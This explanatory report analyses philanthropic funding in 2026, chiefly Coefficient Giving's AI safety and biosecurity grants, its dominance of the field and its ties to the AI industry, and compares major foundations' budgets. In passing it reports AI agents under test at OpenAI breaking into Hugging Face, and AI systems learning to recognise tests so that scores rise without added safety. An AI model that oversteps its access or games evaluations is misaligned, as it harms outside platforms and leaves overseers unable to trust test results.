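Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If together they direct $1 billion a year, that averages $17 million to $33 million each. Oehlsen says that a lack of staff time is the main limit on her teams' work and that they will keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

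Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to get new organisations started. *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Oehlsen thinks many people, especially safety-minded staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by founding organisations than in their current jobs. Applications were still open later that autumn, according to Coefficient Giving's newsletter.

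Tailwind worsens the shortage of grantmakers at first, because helping somebody start an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing an existing grant. It eases the shortage later if the new organisation can use tens of millions of dollars without much further help. Berger expected his teams to weigh this trade-off differently, with some expanding current grantees and others looking for founders.

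### $160 million for Resolution

Coefficient Giving's early AI safety grants were small, but its largest so far is a $160 million commitment to Resolution, a nonprofit. Resolution announced the commitment in July 2026, the month after it started. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put this at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit.

Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, and his colleagues want stronger grounds for confidence than today's tests can offer, because a system's test score can improve without the system becoming safer, for instance if it learns to recognise the test. A mathematical argument gives researchers a firmer check on their work. The staff plan to combine such theory with experiments and to have AI systems do part of the reasoning,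 which they think has only just become possible. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the work may instead uncover reasons why alignment is hard, which would also be useful, though much less welcome.

The grant has two parts:

| | Amount | Share of the grant | Compared with the 2024 budget of $168m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | $108m | 67.5% | 64% |
| Conditional on hiring and computing needs | $52m | 32.5% | 31% |
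| Total | $160m | 100% | 95% |

One new organisation could therefore receive almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together in 2024. The grant is about three and a half times that year's technical safety budget and slightly larger than the $157 million total for more than 200 technical grants in 2025. The announcement doesn't give a time period for the grant, so these comparisons may overstate Resolution's yearly budget. If the money lasts four years, for example, Resolution will spend $40 million a year, about a quarter of the 2024 total.

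Making $52 million conditional limits what Coefficient Giving can lose if Resolution fails to attract enough good researchers. The condition seems sensible for an organisation with almost no record of its own, but it measures Resolution's growth rather than the quality of its research. Even without that money, the remaining $108 million would be a very large sum for such a new nonprofit.

Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database did not list the Resolution, Redwood or Tsimerman grants. When the Resolution grant does appear, the amount listed will depend on whether staff include the conditional part. Open Philanthropy left out the conditional part of the chlorine grant when it listed that one. Resolution also plans to pass a small part of its money to other researchers, so a total could count that money twice.

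Much smaller donors had already funded part of what became Resolution. In August 2023, four people giving away money through Manifund granted $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as a success for its "regranting" programme, in which individuals with good contacts choose grants using other people's money. Manifund was raising money for the programme when it published this, so it had an incentive to pick a flattering example. Still, having more than one funder in the field gave Timaeus more chances to get funding.

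### Four lines of defence against engineered disease

Biosecurity funding has grown at almost the same rate as AI safety funding, from a much lower base. It made up about 15 percent of the two areas' combined total in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) reports that its biosecurity team has awarded hundreds of millions of dollars, and at least $245 million has been awarded since the start of 2024. In spring 2026 the team expected to direct more than $100 million during the year, and by September it had directed well over that amount.

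The team worries most about diseases that people design, perhaps with the help of AI. It also worries about mirror bacteria, which scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, so they could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, has a four-part plan. The first part is protective equipment, especially elastomeric respirators, which are tight-fitting rubber masks that people can clean and reuse. With these, the workers who supply electricity, water and food can keep working while a disease is spreading. The second part is filters and disinfectants that remove germs from the air in buildings before anyone breathes them in. The third is detection systems that can find a new pathogen even when scientists don't know what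 to look for, for example by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The fourth is drugs and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to the new pathogen.

Coefficient Giving does not pursue all four parts of the plan equally. Its 2026 call for proposals had four priorities: physical protection through masks and clean air, safeguards on dangerous technology, policy work, and training people for the field. Only physical protection is also part of the plan. The call placed detection and medical treatments outside its core priorities and warned applicants that Coefficient Giving was much less likely to fund them.

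The preference reflects Snyder-Beattie's argument that masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light are so simple and cheap that using them everywhere could remove most of the existential risk from biology. An attacker might design a pathogen to get around a particular vaccine, but a filter stops particles whatever genes they carry. However, the call also puts ultraviolet light outside the core priorities, even though the team has supported Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on it.

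The grants can be very practical. ProEquip, another grantee, works on stockpiling masks for workers in critical infrastructure. The team also invited ideas such as making air filters out of household textiles or testing whether drug-free nasal sprays reduce the amount of virus in the nose and throat.

Some biosecurity grants are also about AI. The team wants tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, with results clear enough that companies or governments would have to act on them. It also wants outsiders to check whether a well-funded group could get past AI companies' safeguards. Related projects would improve screening by companies that make DNA to order, to catch customers who request dangerous sequences. Coefficient Giving could reasonably count many of these projects as either AI or biosecurity, so the line between the two budgets is less firm than the separate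 totals suggest.

### Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding

Coefficient Giving probably supplied about 70 percent of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Manifund lists the main funders and how much each gave or expects to give, and the entries add up as follows:

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| All other funders | $157m | $850m |
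| Total | $566m | $1,850m |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

The $409 million includes some grants that have little to do with AI. Using the official $351 million gives a share of 69 percent. Counting unpublished governance grants would raise that share. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder "by far" and warns that adding up funders' totals can count some money twice.

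The forecast for 2026 is much less certain. It depends on the other funders giving more than five times as much as in 2025. If they only doubled their giving, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 76 percent instead of falling to 54 percent. Some of the expected donations will probably not arrive on time, so its share may well be above 54 percent.

The best-known of the other funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It recommended $34 million in its 2025 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86 percent went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The AI share was about $29 million, a twelfth of Coefficient Giving's total. Another important funder is Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, mostly between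 $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects.

AI companies also pay for some outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. This is about 2 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The companies also employ many safety researchers, whose salaries aren't included in any of these totals. Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for a smaller share of all AI safety spending than of AI safety philanthropy, though nobody outside the companies can say how much smaller.

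### Dependence on one funder

AI safety is vulnerable because 70 percent of its donations come from Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its own money from one couple. In 2024 the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, showed that it was willing to stop funding whole areas of work. AI safety is in no danger of being dropped at present, but a smaller change of emphasis could still close several organisations, and a new project that Coefficient Giving turns down may have nowhere else to apply.

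AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving for judgement as well as money. Manifund reports that 43 of the 119 Coefficient Giving staff who work on grants are in teams focused on AI. Not all of them choose grants, but if Hazell is right that the world has only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, a large share of those grantmakers probably work at Coefficient Giving. They read the same proposals and talk to each other every day, so they are likely to share some blind spots.

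Berger is aware of this danger. He wants his staff to take more responsibility for solving whole problems, but warns them against treating grantees like subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan. Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and spreads its money across work that would help in many different futures. It has also set up a team under Claire Zabel to plan for the possibility that transformative AI comes very soon, while its other AI teams allow for a wider range of dates. This gives the portfolio some variety, though one organisation's leaders still decide how much.

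A grantee can have several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's principal supporters. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, but it hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

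The very large grants of 2026 may make this harder. Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all of AI safety in its 2025 round. An organisation that hires to match such a budget can't easily go back to relying on smaller donors. Coefficient Giving is counting on future donors, as it is in global health, and its grantees bear much of the risk that those donors won't come.

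The concentration has also become a political issue. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed much of the public fear of AI on a small network of rich donors. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, of whom Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. Open Philanthropy objected to the criticism.

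Weiss-Blatt's claim about who pays fits Manifund's figures well. But polls and protests don't need a billionaire's funding, and sharing a funder doesn't mean that groups take orders or hide their beliefs. Many of the grants pay for technical research that AI companies use. A stronger complaint is that a single funder can decide which criticisms of AI have professional staff, which would be a fair concern even for someone who agrees with every grant.

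### Ties to AI companies and AI wealth

Other critics worry instead that the funder is too close to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. MATS, one of the funder's proudest successes, has supplied a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Coefficient Giving also recruits from the same small pool of people as these companies, where Berger says some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. Grantmakers who may want such jobs later have a reason not to annoy these companies.

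Some close ties are unavoidable in a field this small, and people who understand frontier AI systems have often worked on them. For example, Berger praised MATS in his letter and disclosed in the same passage that his wife had become a research manager there in December 2025. The disclosure helps readers judge his praise, but it does not make him independent of the programme.

The financial ties could matter more. Stan (2026) describes how they might work in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to investigate. Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, which expects philanthropy to receive a great deal of new money from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Berger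 has estimated this at roughly $40 billion a year across all causes if both companies sell shares to the public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

This doesn't mean that Redwood went easy on OpenAI, and Stan offers no evidence that it did. Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from a fortune made at Facebook and Asana. The problem would become more serious if most of the field's donors were AI company employees. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. A donor who still holds shares in a company may hesitate to pay for a campaign that would lower their value. Donors who have sold their shares, or moved them into a fund that has sold them, have less reason to hesitate,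 so the conflict should shrink as donors diversify, though old loyalties may last longer.

A fall in AI share prices would also test the field. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and thought the real chance might be higher. Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI, but gives no figures.

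If such a crash cut all other funders' giving by 80 percent, from the $850 million expected in 2026 to $170 million, and Coefficient Giving still gave $1 billion, it would supply 85 percent of the total. The field would then depend more on Coefficient Giving just when its own donors might also be poorer. Another of Chen's respondents suggested that this may not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. This is partly convincing, but share prices can also collapse because of debt, competition or regulation while the technology keeps improving. In that case, the field would lose funding while its work was still needed.

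Coefficient Giving has acted on one conflict of interest that it can control. It sometimes invests in companies instead of making grants, because some important AI safety and biosecurity work happens in businesses. If it kept the shares that an investment normally brings, it would be funding AI policy work while owning part of companies whose value those policies could affect.

Its October 2026 policy of giving such shares to a malaria charity avoids this. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". The foundation doesn't expect cash from the shares for some time and says it needs ordinary donations as much as ever.

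Giving the shares to a malaria charity was sensible because it has no part in debates about AI. If they had gone to an AI safety group, that group would have had the conflict of interest instead. A slight financial interest remains, since Coefficient Giving already pays for many of the foundation's nets, and a windfall from the shares could let Good Ventures spend that money on something else. This effect is probably too small and indirect to influence anyone's policy work.

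The policy doesn't address the larger financial ties to the AI industry. It doesn't require Moskovitz, Tuna or any other donor to sell AI shares they hold elsewhere, and it can't remove the hope of future gifts from people whose wealth depends on the industry. Coefficient Giving could reduce this remaining conflict of interest by publishing how much of its donors' wealth is in AI companies, so that outsiders could judge the risk.

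## How their budgets compare with other large philanthropies

Several philanthropies outside effective altruism give far more than Coefficient Giving or GiveWell. The Gates Foundation spent $8.47 billion in 2025, about eight times what Coefficient Giving directed and twenty times what GiveWell did. These ratios overstate the gap because the Gates total consists of payments and running costs, while Coefficient Giving and GiveWell mainly count new grants.

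### Approved, paid and spent

The Ford Foundation, which works on inequality and civil rights, reports all three common measures of a year's giving in its audited accounts. Ford Foundation's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026) records $773 million in grants approved and $854 million in grants paid in 2025. Ford paid more than it approved because many of the payments were for older grants, so the amount it still owed grantees fell from $531 million to $450 million. Its total expenditure, which adds salaries, interest and other costs to the grants it approved, was $1.03 billion.

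The choice of measure can affect whether giving appears to rise or fall, as well as by how much. The Gates Foundation awarded $4.5 billion in grants in 2025, down from $5.4 billion in 2024, according to Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*. But the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a record year, in which cash grants rose by nearly half a billion dollars. The foundation paid $7.3 billion to grantees and contractors and spent another $1.17 billion on operations.

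The Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, is awarding grants faster than it pays them. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 10.9 billion kroner in grants awarded and 7.7 billion kroner paid out. By the end of the year, the foundation owed its grantees 26.8 billion kroner, about three and a half years of payments at the 2025 rate.

The table covers 2025, except that Wellcome's figures are for its 2024/25 financial year and GiveWell's are for the year ending 31 January 2026. Kroner are converted at 6.6 to the dollar, roughly the 2025 average, and pounds at the rate Wellcome uses. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

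| Funder | Grants approved | Grants paid | Total charitable spending | Money that other funders may also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | $4.5bn | $7.3bn, with contracts | $8.47bn | Grants to the Global Fund and other grantmakers |
| MacKenzie Scott | $7.17bn | – | – | Gifts to groups that make grants themselves |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | – | $4.3bn | – | No figure |
| Wellcome | $1.6bn | – | $2.5bn | Joint programmes with Gates and Novo Nordisk |
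| Novo Nordisk Foundation | $1.65bn | $1.16bn | – | Joint programmes with Gates and Wellcome |
| Ford Foundation | $0.77bn | $0.85bn | $1.03bn | Grants to intermediaries |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn | – | – | $128m also in GiveWell's total |
| GiveWell | $0.43bn | – | $0.45bn | $128m also in Coefficient Giving's total |

Even the total spending column mixes two methods, since Ford adds its costs to the grants it approved and Gates adds its costs to what it paid. Wellcome, a British foundation that mostly funds health research, reports £1.916 billion in charitable spending, but Si (2026), in *Wellcome's top grantees in fiscal year 2024-2025*, counted nearly £1.2 billion in awards. The difference probably includes research and policy work that Wellcome carries out itself.

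Mike Bloomberg's website says that Bloomberg Philanthropies "distributed" $4.3 billion, which suggests payments. The figure is unusually broad. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Annual Report 2025* says the name covers all of Michael Bloomberg's giving, including his personal gifts and those of his company. The comparable figure for Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would include anything they give without its help.

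MacKenzie Scott, a novelist and the former wife of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, has no public foundation, so her total is the hardest to check. Panorama Global's *Understanding MacKenzie Scott's December 2025 Philanthropic Giving* counts 186 grants in her 2025 round. Recipients can delay disclosing how much they got, and 83 had done so. The report's averages imply that these 83 received about $3.7 billion, more than half of the money.

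### Where Coefficient Giving and GiveWell rank

Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation was "about 10% of a Gates Foundation" in 2025. That is roughly right as a share of the Gates Foundation's total spending, of which Coefficient Giving's $1 billion was 12 percent. But that $1 billion consists largely of new grants, and it equals 22 percent of the Gates Foundation's $4.5 billion in new grants.

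On the same measure, Coefficient Giving gave about 30 percent more than Ford, three-fifths as much as Wellcome or the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and a seventh as much as Scott. GiveWell gave a little over half as much as Ford and a tenth as much as Gates. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together, without the overlap, approved about 29 percent as much as Gates.

These positions could easily change from year to year. Scott gave $2.1 billion in 2023 and $7.1 billion in 2025, according to Newsday. A few large multi-year grants can also change a funder's annual total substantially if it counts them in full when it approves them.

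Donor rankings also leave some people out. eJewishPhilanthropy explains that the Chronicle of Philanthropy's list for 2025 omitted Scott because she did not give the newspaper her records, which helped put Bloomberg first. The Chronicle counts multi-year gifts only in the year donors announce them. Lake (2026), in *MacKenzie Scott, Melinda French Gates, and Lauren Sánchez Bezos*, cites a different count, in which Scott gave more than a third of the $19.2 billion that Americans donated in very large gifts in 2025.

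Ranking by wealth would change the order again. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Lilly Endowment now has more assets than any other American foundation, but paid out only 3 percent of them in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025.

### Money that passes through several funders

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both count the same $128 million, which is the only overlap in the table whose size is known. There may be a smaller overlap because the Gates Foundation has paid into Coefficient Giving's lead-exposure fund, but that fund is too small to change the comparison much.

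Joint programmes cause double counting only if each partner reports the full amount. Gates, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation together set aside $50 million to look for new antibiotics. If each reported the full $50 million, the project would appear as $150 million. A funder's accounts should include only its own share, but its announcements usually give the total.

The risk of double counting is greater when one funder gives money to another. The Gates Foundation paid $304 million in core contributions to the Global Fund in 2025, which the Global Fund then used to make grants. Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation shares worth $4.6 billion that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). A list that included both Buffett's gifts and the foundation's spending would eventually count those billions twice. Groups that pass money on to others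 became one of Scott's four leading themes in 2025, so adding her gifts to those groups' own grants would also overstate the total.

### American giving and worldwide health aid

All of these funders are small compared with American charitable giving as a whole. People, foundations and companies gave an estimated $617.2 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). The combined $1.3 billion from Coefficient Giving and GiveWell equals about 0.2 percent of that total, and the Gates Foundation's spending equals 1.4 percent.

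These percentages are approximate, because Giving USA measures gifts to American charities and some of the two funders' grantees are abroad. Giving USA also counts gifts to grantmaking foundations, about 12 percent of its total, and will count that money again when the foundations give it away.

Foundations gave about $117 billion, or 19 percent of total US charitable giving, according to NonProfit PRO's *Giving USA 2026* (2026). Coefficient Giving and GiveWell's combined giving equals a little over 1 percent of that $117 billion.

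Most American donations stay in the United States. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (2025) puts gifts to American organisations working on international affairs at $35.5 billion in 2024, about 6 percent of what Americans gave in 2025. The funds GiveWell directed equal about 1.2 percent of those gifts.

For global health, aid is a more useful comparison, and most of it comes from governments. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in 2025 that worldwide health aid had fallen from about $50 billion in 2024 to about $39 billion in 2025. GiveWell's $427 million equals 1.1 percent of the 2025 total. The $53 million it granted in 2025 in response to the aid cuts replaced about 0.5 percent of the lost funding.

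Larger commitments would still fill only part of the gap left by falling health aid. If health aid is 25 percent below its 2024 level by 2030, as Coefficient Giving expects, it will have dropped by about $12.5 billion a year. The $4.5 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations averages $1.5 billion a year, or 12 percent of that drop, and there is no commitment yet beyond 2028.

The Gates Foundation is the only funder in the table that gives aid on the scale of a large government. *Where did the Gates Foundation spend its money?* (Si, 2025) counts $26.7 billion in aid over five years, an average of $5.3 billion a year. To offset the fall in health aid between 2024 and 2025, the foundation would have had to roughly triple that annual average and spend all the extra money on health.

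### What the other funders pay for

Gates is also the only one of the other six funders that clearly spends most of its money on health and poverty in poorer countries. The table gives each funder's main causes and the closest available figure for global health.

| Funder | Main causes | Share for global health |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Health, farming and poverty abroad; American education | About 56–66% of grants and contracts |
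| MacKenzie Scott | Education, equity, regranting, environment | No figure |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | Public health, arts, education, environment, cities | No figure |
| Wellcome | Health research, including mental health, infectious disease and climate | Nearly all for health, in rich and poor countries |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Danish and Nordic science, health, the green transition | 28% for human health, in rich and poor countries |
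| Ford Foundation | Civil and human rights, inequality | Not a main cause |

The lower figure for the Gates Foundation includes its global health and global development programmes. The higher one adds its work on maternal health, women's health and family planning, which the foundation lists under gender equality. Both are approximate, because the development programme includes regional offices and emergency relief, which may not work only on health. Another $847 million, about 12 percent, went to the United States.

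The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives much of its money to universities and hospitals in Denmark and nearby countries. Its *2025 Year in Review* divides €1.59 billion into €450 million for human health, €380 million for the green transition and €760 million for Denmark's life sciences. Some of this money helps poorer countries, for example through a school meals programme in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, but medical research in Copenhagen may help them only much later, if at all.

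In Scott's 2025 round, 43 percent of the grants went to groups with a focus outside the United States, up from 18 percent from 2019 to 2024. These percentages are a poor measure of how much she gives to global health, because they are based on the number of grants rather than dollars and could include grants to schools or environmental groups.

Ford gives 30 percent of its grants to civil and human rights, its leading cause, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Ford Foundation in 2024-2025*. Coefficient Giving mostly leaves that cause to other donors. Ford will probably also increase its spending on American democracy. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving doesn't spend more on democracy in the United States because other donors neglect it less than problems elsewhere.

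None of the six lists farm animal welfare or AI safety among its main causes. Gates spent $531 million on agricultural development, but its aim is to help farmers in poorer countries. Gates and the Novo Nordisk Foundation also fund research on making food from carbon dioxide. Such food might one day replace some animal products, but the two foundations fund the research to reduce hunger and climate change.

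Several of these funders spend money on AI to advance medicine and science. The Gates Foundation's partners developed AI tools that help Kenyan nurses and doctors identify dangerous pregnancies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation helped launch the Gefion supercomputer and set aside 50 million kroner, about $8 million, so university researchers could use it. This work depends on reliable AI, but it doesn't study how to prevent catastrophes from more powerful systems.

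Biosecurity is harder to separate from ordinary global health. The Gates Foundation spent $148 million on pneumonia and pandemic preparedness in 2025, more than twice the $65 million that Coefficient Giving granted for biosecurity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave 200 million kroner, about $30 million, for a free AI-powered platform to analyse the genes of pathogens. Better detection would help against a natural or an engineered pandemic, whereas treating pneumonia mostly helps children who are ill now. Coefficient Giving probably gives more than either foundation to work aimed specifically at engineered diseases.

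### Small budgets in small fields

A funder can therefore be small overall and still be the largest in a narrow field. Coefficient Giving's farm animal grants totalled $65 million to $84 million in 2025. That was at most 1 percent of what the Gates Foundation spent, and less than the $102 million the Ford Foundation spent on staff pay and benefits, but it was about a quarter of the world's spending on farm animal advocacy.

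Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. It committed $351 million to the field, slightly more than the $321 million the Gates Foundation spent through its malaria programme. The Gates Foundation could match that AI safety funding with 4 percent of its own budget, but has chosen not to.

The Gates Foundation spent about 20 times as much as GiveWell in 2025, but its malaria programme spent only about twice the $167 million that GiveWell directed to malaria. GiveWell directed $270 million to malaria in 2024, when it made several large multi-year grants. Its $276 million grant for nets in the DRC nearly equals a year of spending by the Gates malaria programme.

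Coefficient Giving's $2 billion for malaria in 2027 and 2028 would average $1 billion a year, about three times the Gates programme's spending in 2025. Gates would still be a significant malaria funder, because part of the $304 million it gives the Global Fund also pays for malaria work, and its research budget helps develop the drugs and vaccines that other funders buy. But GiveWell could soon have more money than Gates to direct to programmes that deliver nets and medicine.

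### How the ranking may change

Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. It would probably overtake the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which expects to award 11.9 billion kroner, about $1.8 billion. It would also exceed the $1.6 billion that Wellcome awarded in 2024/25, though not Wellcome's total spending.

The Gates Foundation will still be much larger. Its 2026 budget is $9 billion, and its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he never expects it to drop below that. The foundation plans to spend $200 billion by the end of 2045, an average of about $10 billion a year. Warren Buffett's 2025 gift was worth more than half of what the foundation spent that year. He gave it nothing in 2026 and has promised his remaining shares to his family's foundations. Bill Gates has pledged almost all his wealth, so the plan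 doesn't depend on further gifts from Buffett.

The biggest changes may come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued this stake at about $130 billion, more than the $110.9 billion the Gates Foundation has distributed since it was founded (Gates Foundation, *Foundation Fact Sheet*). But the OpenAI Foundation has to sell shares, borrow, or receive dividends before it can give that wealth away, and the amount it raises will depend on OpenAI's value at the time.

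The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a useful precedent for the OpenAI Foundation because it also controls the companies that produced its wealth. At the end of 2025, its investments and its shares in those companies were worth about 694 billion Danish kroner, or more than $100 billion, and it paid out only 1.1 percent of that during the year. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out the same share, it would give $1.4 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave in 2025. It would give $6.5 billion at 5 percent and $13 billion at 10 percent, which is more than the Gates Foundation gives.

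The OpenAI Foundation's plans overlap with Coefficient Giving's. Berger says both fund work to make society more resilient to AI, and the foundation hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on using AI against disease. If the foundation spends heavily in these areas, Coefficient Giving's share of their funding could fall sharply even if it gives more each year.

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, Pollard reported. The pledge is not legally binding, and its dollar value depends on the share price. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard cites, each 1 percent of the company that the founders own is worth $15 billion, of which they have pledged $12 billion.

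Anthropic has also pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the same valuation, or $100 billion if Anthropic reached $2 trillion. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, a structure that will let it give directly to groups of people as well as to charities. Anthropic has mentioned helping workers affected by AI as one possibility, so much of the money may not go to causes that Coefficient Giving supports.

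Anthropic's employees are giving too, and about half take part in donation matching. The company matched early employees' donations three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million in shares could direct $4 million to charity. Berger stresses that Anthropic's donors are individuals and says he has "basically no idea" how much they will give through Coefficient Giving.

### Testing the $40 billion estimate

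Berger's estimate of roughly $40 billion a year in new giving starts from a forecast by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10 percent of this each year, as she assumed, the result would be:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

which Berger rounds up. This would be more than four times the Gates Foundation's 2025 spending, but only about 6 percent of all American giving.

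The estimate assumed that both companies would go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, which makes part of the forecast more likely. A listing makes shares easier to sell, but their owners still have to sell or donate them, and whoever manages the donated money has to choose grants.

The 10 percent rate is probably the weakest assumption. Collins and colleagues found that 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion in assets had a median payout of 5.1 percent in 2024, barely above the legal minimum of 5 percent. At that rate, the new assets would produce about $19 billion a year. If share prices also fell by half, that figure would fall to a little over $9 billion, about the size of the Gates Foundation's annual budget.

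Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that AI donors will behave much like earlier rich donors, with payout rates closer to the minimum. But 23 of the 144 foundations in the same sample paid out at least 10 percent, which is some evidence for the faster rate. Donor-advised funds, which many employees use, may also pay out faster. Four large sponsors of these funds held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted in 2025, which implies a payout rate of about 15 percent.

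MacKenzie Scott has given money away quickly and stayed extremely rich. She has given $26 billion and still has $27 billion. *After $26 billion in gifts, MacKenzie Scott is still worth $27 billion* (Lin, 2026) attributes her remaining fortune to Amazon's rising value. Her 2025 gifts equalled about a quarter of that fortune, well above 10 percent. AI donors could do the same if they wanted to, without hiring hundreds of staff, by making large gifts to existing organisations.

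The sums in these forecasts represent different stages, and only the last row of the table below consists of grants.

| | Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130bn | Value of shares on paper |
| Anthropic co-founders' 80 percent | Depends on the share price | Personal pledge |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $75bn at a $1.5tn valuation | Company pledge |
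| New philanthropic assets | $370bn | Ransohoff's forecast |
| New giving | About $40bn a year | Forecast based on those assets |
| Coefficient Giving in 2025 | Over $1bn | Grants approved |

The table's figures don't add up to a meaningful total, because the $370 billion forecast probably includes some of the same shares as the OpenAI and Anthropic rows, and the $40 billion is the yearly giving that the $370 billion might produce.

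Fortune (2026) cites a similar Forbes forecast that about $300 billion in new wealth could go into philanthropy over several years. It also reports that FarmKind, a fundraising platform for farm animal charities, brought in $2.3 million through one campaign and another $200,000 from repeat donors. Its first $250,000 in matching money ran out in less than two days. Coefficient Giving's Lewis Bollard has also helped organise dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming.

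That campaign raised less than 1 percent of what the farm animal field receives in a year. But because the field is so small, even a little of the forecast money would greatly increase its funding. If donors gave $19 billion a year and 2 percent went to farm animals, the field would get $380 million, more than it now receives from all donors. The same amount would add less than 1 percent to worldwide health aid.
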